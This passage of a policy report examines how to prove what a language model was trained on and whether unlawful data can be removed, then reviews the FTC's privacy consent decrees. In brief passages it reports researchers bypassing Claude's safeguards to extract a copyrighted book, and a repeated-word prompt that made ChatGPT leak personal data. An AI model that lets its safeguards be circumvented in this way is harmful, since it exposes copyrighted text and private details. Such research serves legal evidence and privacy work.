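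It helps to test whole collections at once instead of single texts. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Dataset Inference* and could tell which parts of the public corpus a 12-billion-parameter model had trained on, with no false positives in their experiments. A publisher with thousands of articles could do the same, but it would need to compare them with similar articles that the developer certainly never saw.

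Checking whether a test can identify a model's training texts takes comparable texts that the model was not trained on, and these are hard to find. Researchers often use texts written after the model's release, which differ from older ones in dates, names and topics. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight published sets of test data. In every one, they separated the training texts from the others better than the best published test, without using the model. Good results on those sets may therefore have measured little more than the age of the texts.

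### Why there is no clean comparison

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. A test can serve as proof only if we know how often it would flag a model that was not trained on the disputed text. That requires knowing what result the test would give if the same model had been trained in the same way on the same corpus without that text.

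The ideal comparison is with the same model trained without the disputed text, but no such model exists. An outsider cannot train one without the developer's corpus, and the developer would have to repeat an extremely expensive training run. Reference models trained on other data are an imperfect substitute, because they may predict a text less accurately for reasons unrelated to whether the suspect model was trained on it. For example, if the suspect model's training data included ten reviews that quote a novel and the reference models' data included none, the test may wrongly indicate that the suspect model was trained on the novel itself.

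Membership inference is useful despite this objection. A developer that checks its own corpus for contamination can confirm a hit by looking the text up, and a publisher can use a positive result to decide where to investigate. Neither use requires a known error rate, but an accusation in court does. Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence as sound: texts planted at random, and long passages that the model reproduces.

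### Planted markers

Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps so that they could recognise copies. An author can similarly add to their text a random string or sentence that appears nowhere else.

The random choice removes the need for a clean model. Suppose an author generates 1,000 random strings of the same form, picks one by lot, hides it in a web page and keeps the other 999 private. After the developer releases its model, the author measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never saw the page, the published string is no different from the rest, so it is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it comes among the k lowest losses is

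p = k / 1,000

If the string ranks first, the chance of a false accusation is one in a thousand. The author can lower that chance by generating more strings and does not need to know anything about the rest of the corpus.

But a model rarely remembers a random string it has seen only once. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks*, looked for long random-looking codes that happened to be in the training corpus of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect those that appeared at least 90 times. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted invented sentences into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Their best AUC for detecting the sentences was about 0.75, even with 1,000 repetitions of a sentence.

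Repetition also makes a marker easier to remove. Filters that delete duplicate pages and trim repeated passages, like those used on the Olmo 3 corpus, may strip out a string that appears hundreds of times, and a developer that knows about markers could search for them. A large publisher could spread a marker across thousands of different pages, which a blogger cannot do. A marker also works only if someone plants it before the developer collects the page.

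### Extracting memorised books

A model that can recite a long passage was almost certainly trained on it. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recite books in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. They slid a 100-token window along each book, gave a model the first 50 tokens of the window and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. That probability is the product of 50 token probabilities, so it is very low unless the model assigns each token a probability close to 1.

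To have a 50% chance of producing a given 50-token passage, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. A model that gave each correct token a 25% chance, which would be good guessing for unfamiliar prose, would produce the passage about once in 10^30 attempts. Extraction does not need a clean comparison model because coincidence is not a serious explanation for a match.

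Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had a better than 50% chance of reproducing passages from about 42% of the first Harry Potter book word for word. The figure for Meta's comparable 2023 model was about 4%. Researchers later got Llama 3.1 70B to produce nearly the whole book from the opening words of its first chapter. The model had also memorised most of George Orwell's *1984*.

For most books, far less of the text could be extracted. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, was about 0.13%. Kadrey is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta. Extraction would have given him almost no evidence, but his lawyers learned through discovery how Meta had obtained pirated books. Failing to extract a text from a model does not show that the developer left it out of the training data.

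Extraction also works on some closed models. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used only the access that paying customers have. After bypassing the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from it nearly word for word. They recovered only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused to continue. A low extraction rate on a closed model may therefore reflect its filters more than its training data.

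Privacy regulators would care more about ordinary people's details than about novels. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on prompts that made ChatGPT repeat one word until it began producing other text. They recovered more than 10,000 passages that matched pages on the web, some with names and contact details. The method shows that a corpus held personal data, but a particular person cannot rely on it to find their own.

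Someone who uses extraction in court may have to disclose the attempts that failed. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, the *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) quotes reasoning that if the publishers present times when Anthropic's safeguards failed, Anthropic must be able to show how often they worked. Anthropic also produced a random sample of five million prompts and outputs.

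### What would satisfy a court or regulator

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who can get it | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records | What the developer obtained, from where, and sometimes which model used it | Parties to a lawsuit, regulators with legal powers | Emails, files, training records | The developer may have lost, withheld or destroyed them |
| Membership inference | That a text, or better a collection, was probably in the corpus | Researchers | The model's probabilities for a chosen text | Unknown rate of false positives |
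| Planted markers | That the corpus included the marked material | Anyone who planted them in time | Usually the model's probabilities | Needs many repetitions |
| Extraction | That the model memorised a passage | Anyone with the model, some paying customers | Open weights, or many prompts | Misses most texts |

Membership inference alone would probably not persuade an American court. Judges there decide whether to admit scientific evidence partly on its known or potential error rate, and nobody can supply that rate for a test of a single text in a frontier model. Testers also cannot see the probabilities that most closed models assign to a text of their choice. A marker that ranks first among thousands has an exact error rate, so it should fare much better if its owner can document that it was drawn at random.

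In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court relied on extraction when it ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The judges held that the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be chance. They also treated the memorised lyrics in the model as copies, which went further than Alsup had needed to go. The judgment was open to appeal.

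But extraction cannot show where a developer got a text. Llama could have learned Harry Potter from a pirate library, a purchased copy or thousands of quotations on fan sites. Claude's ability to recite the same book does not contradict Anthropic's statement about LibGen and PiLiMi, because Anthropic also scanned millions of books it had bought. Unless the pirated file contains a distinctive scanning error, extraction would yield the same text from either copy. Yet Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully keep a library of books it had bought and scanned, but not one of pirated copies, over which it later settled for $1.5 billion.

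Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue on similar grounds that compliance depends on the history of the data and not on a model's outputs, since unlawful copying is complete once the copy is made. They also assume that unlicensed training infringes copyright. Alsup rejected that view, but their point about acquisition holds under his ruling. A court needs records to decide how a developer obtained its data, and a test on the model mainly helps a plaintiff gather enough evidence to ask for them.

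Under the GDPR's accountability rule, European regulators can demand records of personal data without waiting for a lawsuit. A developer that cannot produce them is in the same position as Anthropic when Alsup counted the missing spreadsheet against it. Written answers alone would be a poor substitute for records, as the FTC found with OkCupid. A regulator could plant its own markers on web pages before a training run, ask the developer whether it had collected those pages, and check the answer against the developer's files.

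## Could unlawful data be removed from a frontier model?

Suppose a developer trained a frontier model on 15 trillion tokens. A data supplier had obtained 0.1% of them, or 15 billion tokens, by unlawfully copying private messages from a chat app. At 30 tokens a message, that is 500 million messages. The developer finds out two years after releasing the model. By then it has released two successors, each trained partly on text generated by the original model.

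The only sure way to remove the messages from these models is to retrain them without the messages. Cheaper methods can make a model less likely to repeat what it learned, but they cannot guarantee that nothing remains. The developer would have had better options if it had planned for removal before training.

*AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods by when the developer has to act. It uses "disgorgement" to mean removing the effects of particular data from a model, whereas the FTC's orders required companies to delete the whole model. If nobody can remove those effects separately, disgorgement in the paper's sense also requires deleting the whole model, as LaLonde points out in *Explaining model disgorgement*.

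| When the developer acts | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Retrain without the data | Certain |
| After training | Unlearning | Statistical |
| During training | Train separate sub-models on separate parts of the corpus | Certain |
| Before training | Train on synthetic data instead | Certain |
| Before training | Design the training so that no record has much effect (differential privacy) | Statistical |

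### Deleting the files

The developer could delete its copies of the messages without changing its models' weights. This would keep the messages out of its next training corpus and prevent anyone from stealing them from its servers. But the models could still repeat any messages they had memorised, and the developer would keep whatever it had gained from the data.

Finding unlawful data in a training corpus takes good records. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), deletion laws usually assume that data belongs to a particular user account, but developers rarely organise training examples that way. The developer would need to trace the supplier's dataset through every filtered, merged and shuffled version of the corpus.

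Deleting the files too early would also rule out other remedies. The developer needs the messages to make the model unlearn them, to build a filter that recognises them and to test whether either method worked. A regulator could instead have an independent party hold the only copy until the tests are finished.

### Retraining from scratch

If the developer finds every copy of the messages, it can train a new model that they have never influenced. Frontier developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but a common rule of thumb gives a rough figure:

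operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the model uses one trillion parameters to process each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 62.5 million hours. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $125 million, and 100,000 chips would finish it in about 26 days. Retraining all three models at this size would cost $375 million. The actual cost could be several times higher, because newer models tend to use more computing power and the estimate leaves out staff, failed runs and later training that turns a raw model into a product.

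Bogen and colleagues say that retraining is often prohibitively expensive. That is true for most companies, and for any company that had to retrain after every individual erasure request, although developers could handle such requests in batches. But a $375 million retraining run would cost a quarter of what Anthropic agreed to pay in the Bartz settlement, so the largest developers could probably afford to retrain once after a serious breach.

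Retraining would also force customers who had built software on the old model to retest that software and perhaps rewrite parts of it. Even two models trained on identical data can behave differently enough to break products that depend on them, according to Achille and colleagues.

Utsunomiya and colleagues propose a way to avoid retraining a model from scratch. The developer would save frequent checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during training. If a source turned out to be unlawful, the developer would go back to the last checkpoint from before the model was trained on that source and continue on clean data. This could work well if the messages were added during fine-tuning, near the end of training, but it would not help if the developer had shuffled them into the main corpus. Models learn from large batches of text, and a batch of four million tokens would contain about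 4,000 from the messages, so even the earliest checkpoint would be affected.

### Planning for removal

The developer could instead have divided its corpus into 100 parts, or shards, of 150 billion tokens each, trained a separate sub-model on each shard and combined the sub-models' answers. If all the messages were in one shard, the developer could drop the sub-model trained on it at almost no cost, or retrain that sub-model without the messages for about 1% of the cost of a full run ($1.25 million on the figures above).

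This works only if the developer kept the messages together from the start. If it had assigned documents to shards at random, each shard would contain about five million messages, and it would have to retrain all 100. Even 1,000 messages scattered at random would almost certainly reach every shard. The developer therefore has to sort its data by source before training, which requires provenance records. It cannot make a finished model compatible with these methods afterwards, and Bogen and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example.

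Sharding also makes a model worse, because each sub-model learns from less data. Sorting shards by source can increase this loss of quality, since a sub-model trained only on chat messages learns little else. Achille and colleagues reproduce results from seven image-classification tasks in which sharding reduced the work of removal to as little as 0.3% of full retraining, but the models made more errors. The language experiment they cite used no more than 14 shards. A developer could limit the damage by isolating only its riskiest sources, such as purchased datasets whose seller cannot document consent, but if it knows which sources those are, it could leave them out instead.

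Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. In its standard form, a number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it)

Differential privacy limits how much any one message can affect a trained model. With ε = 1, including a message can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. For k messages the limit rises to e^(kε), which is about 22,000 for ten messages and too large to be a useful limit for 500 million. The method could therefore protect someone with one or two messages in the corpus, but it would not remove the effect of the whole collection. The noise it adds also lowers the model's quality, and in 2023 Achille and colleagues described the method as untested on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

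The developer could also have trained one model on the messages, used it to write synthetic messages as unlike the real ones as possible, and trained the released model only on those. When Achille and colleagues tried this with pictures of flowers, a classifier trained on the synthetic set was 52% accurate, against 96% for one trained on the real pictures. Synthetic text probably works better, since frontier developers already train on it. But someone would still have had to train a model on the real messages, which is the unlawful use the method is meant to avoid.

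### Removal, suppression and learned knowledge

Bogen and colleagues argue that researchers and policymakers confuse several different goals that are all called "unlearning". Removing data means producing a model that the data never influenced. Suppressing outputs means making a model less likely to show something to its users, whatever its weights contain. Neither necessarily erases what Bogen and colleagues call latent information, which a model derives from patterns across many texts.

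Suppose one of the 500 million messages mentions that a particular man has diabetes. Retraining the model without that message would remove its influence. But if a user typed in the man's age, address and shopping habits, the retrained model might still guess his condition, because it had learned from other people's data how such details correlate with diabetes. A filter on the original model could stop the chatbot from stating his condition, but the message would still have helped to shape the weights.

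Bogen and colleagues show the same gap with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something that looks like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs with the character in them.

The right goal depends on which wrong the law is trying to remedy. If the wrong is that nobody asked the senders for consent, removing the messages addresses it and a filter does not. If the wrong is that the chatbot reveals someone's phone number, a filter may be enough. Removal may not be, because a model can produce a number it never saw by combining patterns from other numbers. The people who sent the 500 million messages could complain of both wrongs.

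### Unlearning and what comes back

Most unlearning methods for language models continue to train the finished model. One approach lowers the model's loss on material it should keep, while raising the loss on material it should forget:

minimise loss(texts to keep) − λ × loss(texts to forget)

The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the method pushes the model to forget. If it is too high, or if the developer leaves out the first term, the model forgets much more than intended. Bogen and colleagues class most of these methods as suppression, because the methods make certain outputs less likely but do not show that the data has stopped influencing the model.

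Ordinary compression can undo unlearning. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, a step known as quantisation. Unlearning tends to change each weight only slightly, so rounding can cancel the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.315, for example, rounding to the nearest tenth gives 0.3 in both cases. *QUAIL*, a 2026 paper, reports that after compression to 4 bits per weight, more than 99.9% of weights fell into the same rounding interval in the original and unlearned models.

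*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) tested several methods on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. It found that 8-bit versions, which are rounded less, mostly stayed close to the uncompressed ones, while 4-bit versions got much worse. One method seemed to make the model forget almost completely even at 4 bits, but methods of its type do so by damaging the model's general abilities.

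Newer unlearning methods are more durable. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) still lost some of its effect after 4-bit compression. The model's score for answering questions about news stories it was meant to forget rose from 19.4 to 28.8, and its score for reciting them rose from 1.1 to 5.8. On books, neither score rose. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method whose unlearning mostly survived both 8-bit and 4-bit compression, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports more lasting results from changing only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

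A regulator could not assume that these improvements would carry over to a frontier model. Researchers typically test on benchmarks made from news and books, and the Llama 2 model is more than a hundred times smaller than the one in the worked case. The better methods resist one known way of recovering the material, but someone may find another. To check the result properly, the regulator would need to compare the unlearned model with one trained without the messages, and unlearning is supposed to avoid the expense of training that second model.

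### Filters

A filter blocks certain answers before users see them but leaves the model itself unchanged. When the ICO consulted on generative AI, developers and industry groups mostly argued that retraining a model to erase personal data was impractical or not technically feasible, and that filters on the finished product should be enough, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*.

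Regulators have partly accepted this. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. It acknowledged that removing a person's details from a trained model was still an open problem, as Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

The EDPB took a similar position in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping* (2026), a draft conceding that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Under the guidelines, if a model reveals sensitive data that a crawler picked up by accident, such as someone's health or sexual orientation, the developer should immediately block the data, for example with a stronger filter. In the longer term, the developer should consider unlearning, which the board says could replace filters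 or retraining if it ever guarantees deletion. The guidelines do not cover stolen private messages, but the technical problem is the same.

Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a commentary published by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that filters only hide data that remains in the weights. The EDPB based its approach partly on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that gave search engines some leeway over sensitive data. A search engine can remove a link for the person who asks, and that person can check that it has gone, but someone whose messages were used to train a model has no equivalent remedy.

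GPT-4.1's refusals in the book-extraction experiments suggest that a filter is still useful. But to block 500 million messages, the developer would have to keep a copy or detailed description of them for comparison, and the filter might miss a paraphrase. If the developer had published the model's weights, anyone could run the model without the filter.

### Checkpoints, distilled models and successors

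The messages may have influenced many models besides the released one. They also influenced any checkpoints the developer saved after they entered training, and an order that covered only the released model would let the developer resume training from one of those checkpoints. The developer may also have distilled the model by training a smaller one to imitate its answers. Customers may have fine-tuned their own versions, which keep most of the original weights.

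The influence is weaker in the two successors, which learned from the original model's text and not from its weights. If that text made up 5% of each successor's corpus and influence passed on proportionally, the messages would account for one part in 20,000 of each successor. But influence passes on unevenly. Most messages would probably leave no identifiable trace, while a phone number that the original had memorised could appear in its text and end up intact in a successor.

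The developer could look for copied passages by comparing the original model's writing with the messages, if it had kept both. If it found a few hundred, it could filter them out of the successors' answers and delete them from the corpus before the next training run. If it had not recorded which model wrote which text, it would have to search all the text.

### Three scenarios in European law

According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), whether a company may keep using a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data depends on whether the model still contains personal data and on who is using it.

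In the simplest scenario, the same company trains and operates the model, and the model retains personal data. If a regulator orders the company to delete that data, the company may not keep processing it in the model. Without such an order, the regulator must decide case by case whether the original breach also makes the later use unlawful. If the company relies on legitimate interests for that use, the breach counts against the company when the regulator weighs those interests against people's rights. The original model in the worked case fits this scenario if it has memorised any of the messages.

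If another company operates the model, such as a bank that licensed it, the EDPB expects that company to make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, and it should be more thorough when the risk to the people in the data is greater. Once a regulator had published a finding about the 500 million messages, the bank could hardly claim to be unaware of it. Business customers therefore have a reason to ask developers for provenance records, although they may have little bargaining power to get them.

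If, however, the developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not affect the lawfulness of using it. The regulator can still punish the original training. The developer must demonstrate that the model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of getting a person's data out of it, by a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

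In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board added guidelines on anonymisation. Iceland's Data Protection Authority writes in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) that regulators should ask whether someone could single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about a person. A frontier developer would struggle to pass this test, given how cheaply researchers extracted personal details from ChatGPT. A successor model that had learned only general patterns from the original model's output would have a better chance.

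The EDPB also says a regulator can fine a company, temporarily suspend its processing or make it erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that part cannot be erased on its own, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. The regulator may consider how serious the breach was, what risks people face, how much personal data is involved, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could fix the problem by retraining. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

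### Can a later fix cure unlawful training?

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that no later fix can. They grant developers the best possible case, in which unlearning or a filter works so well that the repaired model gives every answer with the same probability as one retrained without the data:

P(answer | prompt, repaired model) = P(answer | prompt, retrained model)

Even then, they argue, the developer remains liable, because it broke the law when it copied the data. A thief who returns stolen goods may get a lighter sentence but has still committed theft. They add that the weights may count as an unlawful copy if anyone can recover the original text from them, even if a filter keeps that text out of the model's output. Contracts and unfair-competition law can also forbid collecting the data even where copyright law permits training on it.

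The economic argument for requiring more than deletion is that a developer keeps the benefits of unlawful data after deleting the files. The data saved it the cost of a licence and helped it release a good model sooner. If deletion is the only consequence, it makes sense for a company to take the data and risk getting caught.

Most of this reasoning comes from copyright, contract and unfair-competition law, so it does not automatically extend to private messages. The argument is strongest on liability for past conduct. A regulator can fine the developer for having included 500 million private messages in its corpus, however thoroughly it removes them now.

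The argument is weaker on the separate question of whether the developer may keep using the model. The EDPB accepts that a truly anonymous model can stay in use after unlawful training. Utsunomiya and colleagues themselves recommend retraining from a clean checkpoint as a way to show that a model does not rely on the disputed source. They therefore accept that a developer can continue, but only with a different model.

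The main objection to going further and destroying all three models is that it would be disproportionate. The messages were 0.1% of the original corpus, and probably a far smaller part of what shaped the successors. Deletion would take the models away from every customer and discard what they had learned from the other 99.9%. Bogen and colleagues consider requiring a whole model to be erased at one person's request an extreme and over-broad reading of the GDPR. Wilf-Townsend made a similar objection to the FTC's deletion orders.

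But a breach can be serious even when the unlawful data is a small share of the corpus. The same 500 million messages would make up 1% of a 1.5-trillion-token corpus and 0.01% of a 150-trillion-token corpus, but the harm to the senders would be the same. If regulators judged only by share, a developer could make any breach look trivial by collecting more data. The EDPB's factors avoid this because they include the volume of personal data and the gravity of the breach.

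Based on those factors, a regulator could reasonably treat the three models differently. The original is two years old and the developer has already replaced it twice, so withdrawing it and its checkpoints would cost fairly little. Destroying the successors would cost far more and protect the senders less. The regulator could let the developer keep them in service behind filters, on condition that its next full training run excluded the messages and any text the original model wrote. Excluding so little data would add almost nothing to the cost of a run the developer already planned. The regulator could enforce this condition only if the developer had recorded which model wrote each synthetic text in its corpus. It would need a fine to address the profits and the head start.

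## Do consent decrees and audits change what companies do?

If a regulator lets a developer keep its models in return for cleaning up its next training corpus, it needs a way to enforce that promise for years. In the United States the usual tool is a consent decree. Google, Twitter and Facebook all settled with the FTC in 2011, and all three later paid penalties for breaking their orders. The orders didn't stop the companies from misleading their users, but they let the FTC fine them for it.

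### How an FTC order works

As with OkCupid, a first deceptive practice normally brings no fine, but the FTC can seek one when a company breaks a consent order, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744?* explains. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy?* (2018) calls this one free "bite at the apple". Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088, the maximum for penalties since January 2025 according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. Each day of a continuing failure to comply counts as a separate violation, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*.

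FTC consent orders usually last 20 years. Facebook's order barred it from misrepresenting how it protected and shared personal information, and required it to run a written privacy programme and hire an outside firm to assess that programme every two years. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, lists the smaller duties. A company must write an initial compliance report, keep any document that casts doubt on its compliance, and answer the FTC's questions within ten days. Facebook had to send the FTC its first assessment, but later ones only on request.

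The penalty for a breach depends on how a court counts violations. Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, gives the example of a company that fails to make a supplier sign a privacy pledge. That is arguably one violation, with a maximum penalty of $53,088. If the court counted each day as a violation, a year-long failure could cost $19.4 million. If it counted each of 87 million users, the maximum would be about $4.6 trillion. No court is likely to award that much, and the law sets only a ceiling, so the parties negotiate the actual penalty.

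How easily a breach can be punished also depends on who issued the order. If the FTC issued it, the Justice Department can sue for civil penalties and needs to show only that the company probably broke the order. If a federal court issued it, the FTC has to bring a contempt case, which needs stronger evidence and, in Gray's account, rarely produces money in privacy cases. The 2026 OkCupid order is a court order, so breaking it could be harder to punish than Facebook's breach was.

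### Facebook under its first order

When the FTC settled with Facebook, an app could collect data about its users' friends who had never installed it. In May 2012 Facebook added a notice about this to its main privacy settings page. The settlement order became final in August. Four months later Facebook removed the notice but kept sharing the data, according to FTC (2019). Friends' apps could still collect information about users who chose the strictest sharing settings, unless those users found a separate page and opted out.

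Aleksandr Kogan's survey app used its access to Facebook in 2014 to harvest data for Cambridge Analytica. EPIC (2018) puts the number of people affected at 87 million. The FTC alleged that Facebook did not screen developers before giving them access and only required them to accept its terms. It also alleged that Facebook often decided whether to enforce those terms based on whether it was making money from the developer.

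Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop apps from collecting friends' data, but told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year. The FTC alleged that some of the sharing went on until at least June 2018, nearly six years into the order.

The Daily Herald reported that Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls. PwC judged three times that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The third report covered 2015 to 2017. Facebook demanded the deletion of the harvested data in December 2015, so it knew about a serious failure during the period PwC was assessing.

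The first report, in 2013, contained a warning about phone makers and other device manufacturers. Some of them could retrieve data about users' friends even when those friends thought they had blocked outside sharing. Facebook argued that the order allowed this because the manufacturers were its service providers. According to IAPP, assessors found the problem and dismissed it. The FTC had the 2013 report five years before the New York Times exposed the arrangement, so a more thorough assessment would not have helped unless someone at the agency acted on it.

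The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes a June 2019 report to Facebook in which PwC changed its verdict. PwC had not finished its work, but wrote that on completion it would have judged the company's controls ineffective. It faulted Facebook for lacking a proper process for handling misuse of data by outsiders, mismanaging privacy training and not properly vetting new products. By then a former Cambridge Analytica employee had gone to the press, Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg, and the FTC had been investigating for more than a year.

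### The $5 billion penalty and the second order

In late 2018, IAPP commentary doubted that the FTC could get a significant sum out of Facebook under the existing order. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any regulator had previously imposed. That was about 9% of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, more than twice the 4% that the GDPR allows, but only about 27 days of revenue at the rate Facebook was then earning. The commissioners approved the deal 3–2, with the two Democrats dissenting because they thought it did not go far enough.

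The settlement came with a new 20-year order that reached into how Facebook makes decisions:

- A privacy committee of independent directors oversees the programme, and only this committee can remove the compliance officers.
- Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify compliance every quarter, and a false certificate exposes them to personal civil and criminal penalties.
- Facebook must review the privacy effects of every new or changed product before launch, and write down what it decided.
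- It must tell the FTC within 30 days of discovering that the data of 500 or more users has been compromised.
- The assessor must do its own sampling and testing, and the FTC can approve or remove it.

Critics told The Hill that this created a paper trail but didn't change Facebook's business model. The order did limit some uses of data. Facebook can't use phone numbers people gave it for security to target ads, and it needs express consent before using face recognition in ways that go well beyond what it has told people.

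The next assessor was more critical. Its first report under the new order found "gaps and weaknesses", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. It also credited Facebook with a real effort to rebuild its programme. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the company had built checks on consent for face recognition and on the use of security phone numbers. The assessment is the best public evidence that a decree changed Facebook's practices, although the published version omits much of the detail.

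### The fight over changing the order

In May 2023 the FTC used the assessor's criticisms to support a proposal to bar Meta, formerly Facebook, from using minors' data for advertising or algorithms, and from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* reports that the commissioners voted 3–0 to make the proposal, but that one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the limits on minors' data were closely enough related to the original violations.

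Meta replied that only the federal court that had approved the settlement could change it. The judge, Timothy Kelly, ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the agreement. In January 2025 the Commission rejected Meta's argument (FTC, *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*). In May an appeals court reversed Kelly and sent the case back to him, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

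Meta renewed its challenge, and the government answered in April 2026 that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law lets the Commission modify its own orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*, 2026). *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening* (Yuan and Swift, 2026) reports that the outcome could stop Meta from training AI on minors' data. That would put a limit on training data into the decree of a company that builds large models. By autumn 2026, more than three years after the proposal, Meta's lawyer was still telling Kelly that his court alone had authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

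Changing a consent decree is slow when the company resists, so the FTC would do better to cover training data in the original order than to add it later.

### Google, Twitter and TikTok

Google broke its order much sooner. It had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies, but it did. In August 2012, less than a year after its order took effect, it paid $22.5 million. The first outside assessment of Google covered the same period, but Gray found no mention of the Safari case in the published version.

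Twitter's breach of its order took much longer to come to light. The FTC alleged that from 2013 to 2019 Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target advertising. Twitter paid $150 million in May 2022, eleven years after the order.

These cases can't show how many violations the orders prevented, because compliance doesn't make the news. Some evidence suggests that companies find decrees a burden. In August 2026, TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to settle a children's privacy suit, with $300 million due at once and the rest only after a court ended a 2019 decree against its predecessor, Musical.ly (Ortutay, 2026, *TikTok settles children's privacy suit with DOJ for $400 million*).

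TikTok was in effect willing to pay $100 million to end a seven-year-old order. A company wouldn't offer that much to escape an order it could ignore, though TikTok may mainly have feared the larger penalties for violating one.

On 21 September, Judge George Wu rejected the FTC-TikTok settlement over children's privacy, which would have ended the decree (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy*, 2026). He had said he could not tell whether ending the decree suited the claimed change in circumstances (Shepardson, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*, 2026). According to Law360's *'So What?'*, the Justice Department had given him no reason to end it.

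### Why the assessors missed so much

The FTC's Google and Facebook orders required an "assessment", a looser term than "audit", although the head of its consumer protection bureau said when they were announced that auditors would make sure the companies kept their privacy promises. Both companies chose an attestation, in which managers state what their privacy programme does and an outside firm looks for evidence that supports the statement. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to "a high-jump over a bar of their own design".

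Google's managers gave their assessor seven points to check, none of which covered whether the company had told its users the truth. The points included having a written privacy programme, having staff work on it and adjusting it as the business changed. Facebook's programme consisted of nine such points backed by 61 controls, according to documents that EPIC obtained.

The testing could also be superficial. Accountants can count asking an employee a question as a test. Gray uses passwords to illustrate the difference between an assessor and an auditor. An assessor checks that a company has a policy against weak passwords, whereas an auditor tries to set one. At Facebook, an auditor could have run an equivalent test in an afternoon by opening two accounts, choosing the strictest settings on one, installing an app from the other and checking what data the app received.

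The broad scope of the assessments made things worse. The published version of Google's 2012 assessment was 22 pages long, for a company with dozens of products, and sorted everything Google knew about its users into three categories. Gray found no sign in either company's reports that anyone had mapped where personal data came from and where it went. Without such a map, an assessor can't notice data going somewhere it shouldn't. Provenance records serve the same purpose for a training corpus.

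The company also chose and paid the assessor, so an assessor that found too many problems risked losing a client. Gray points out that the US body that inspects auditors listed serious problems in more than a third of PwC's financial audits in 2011, including too much trust in what managers said.

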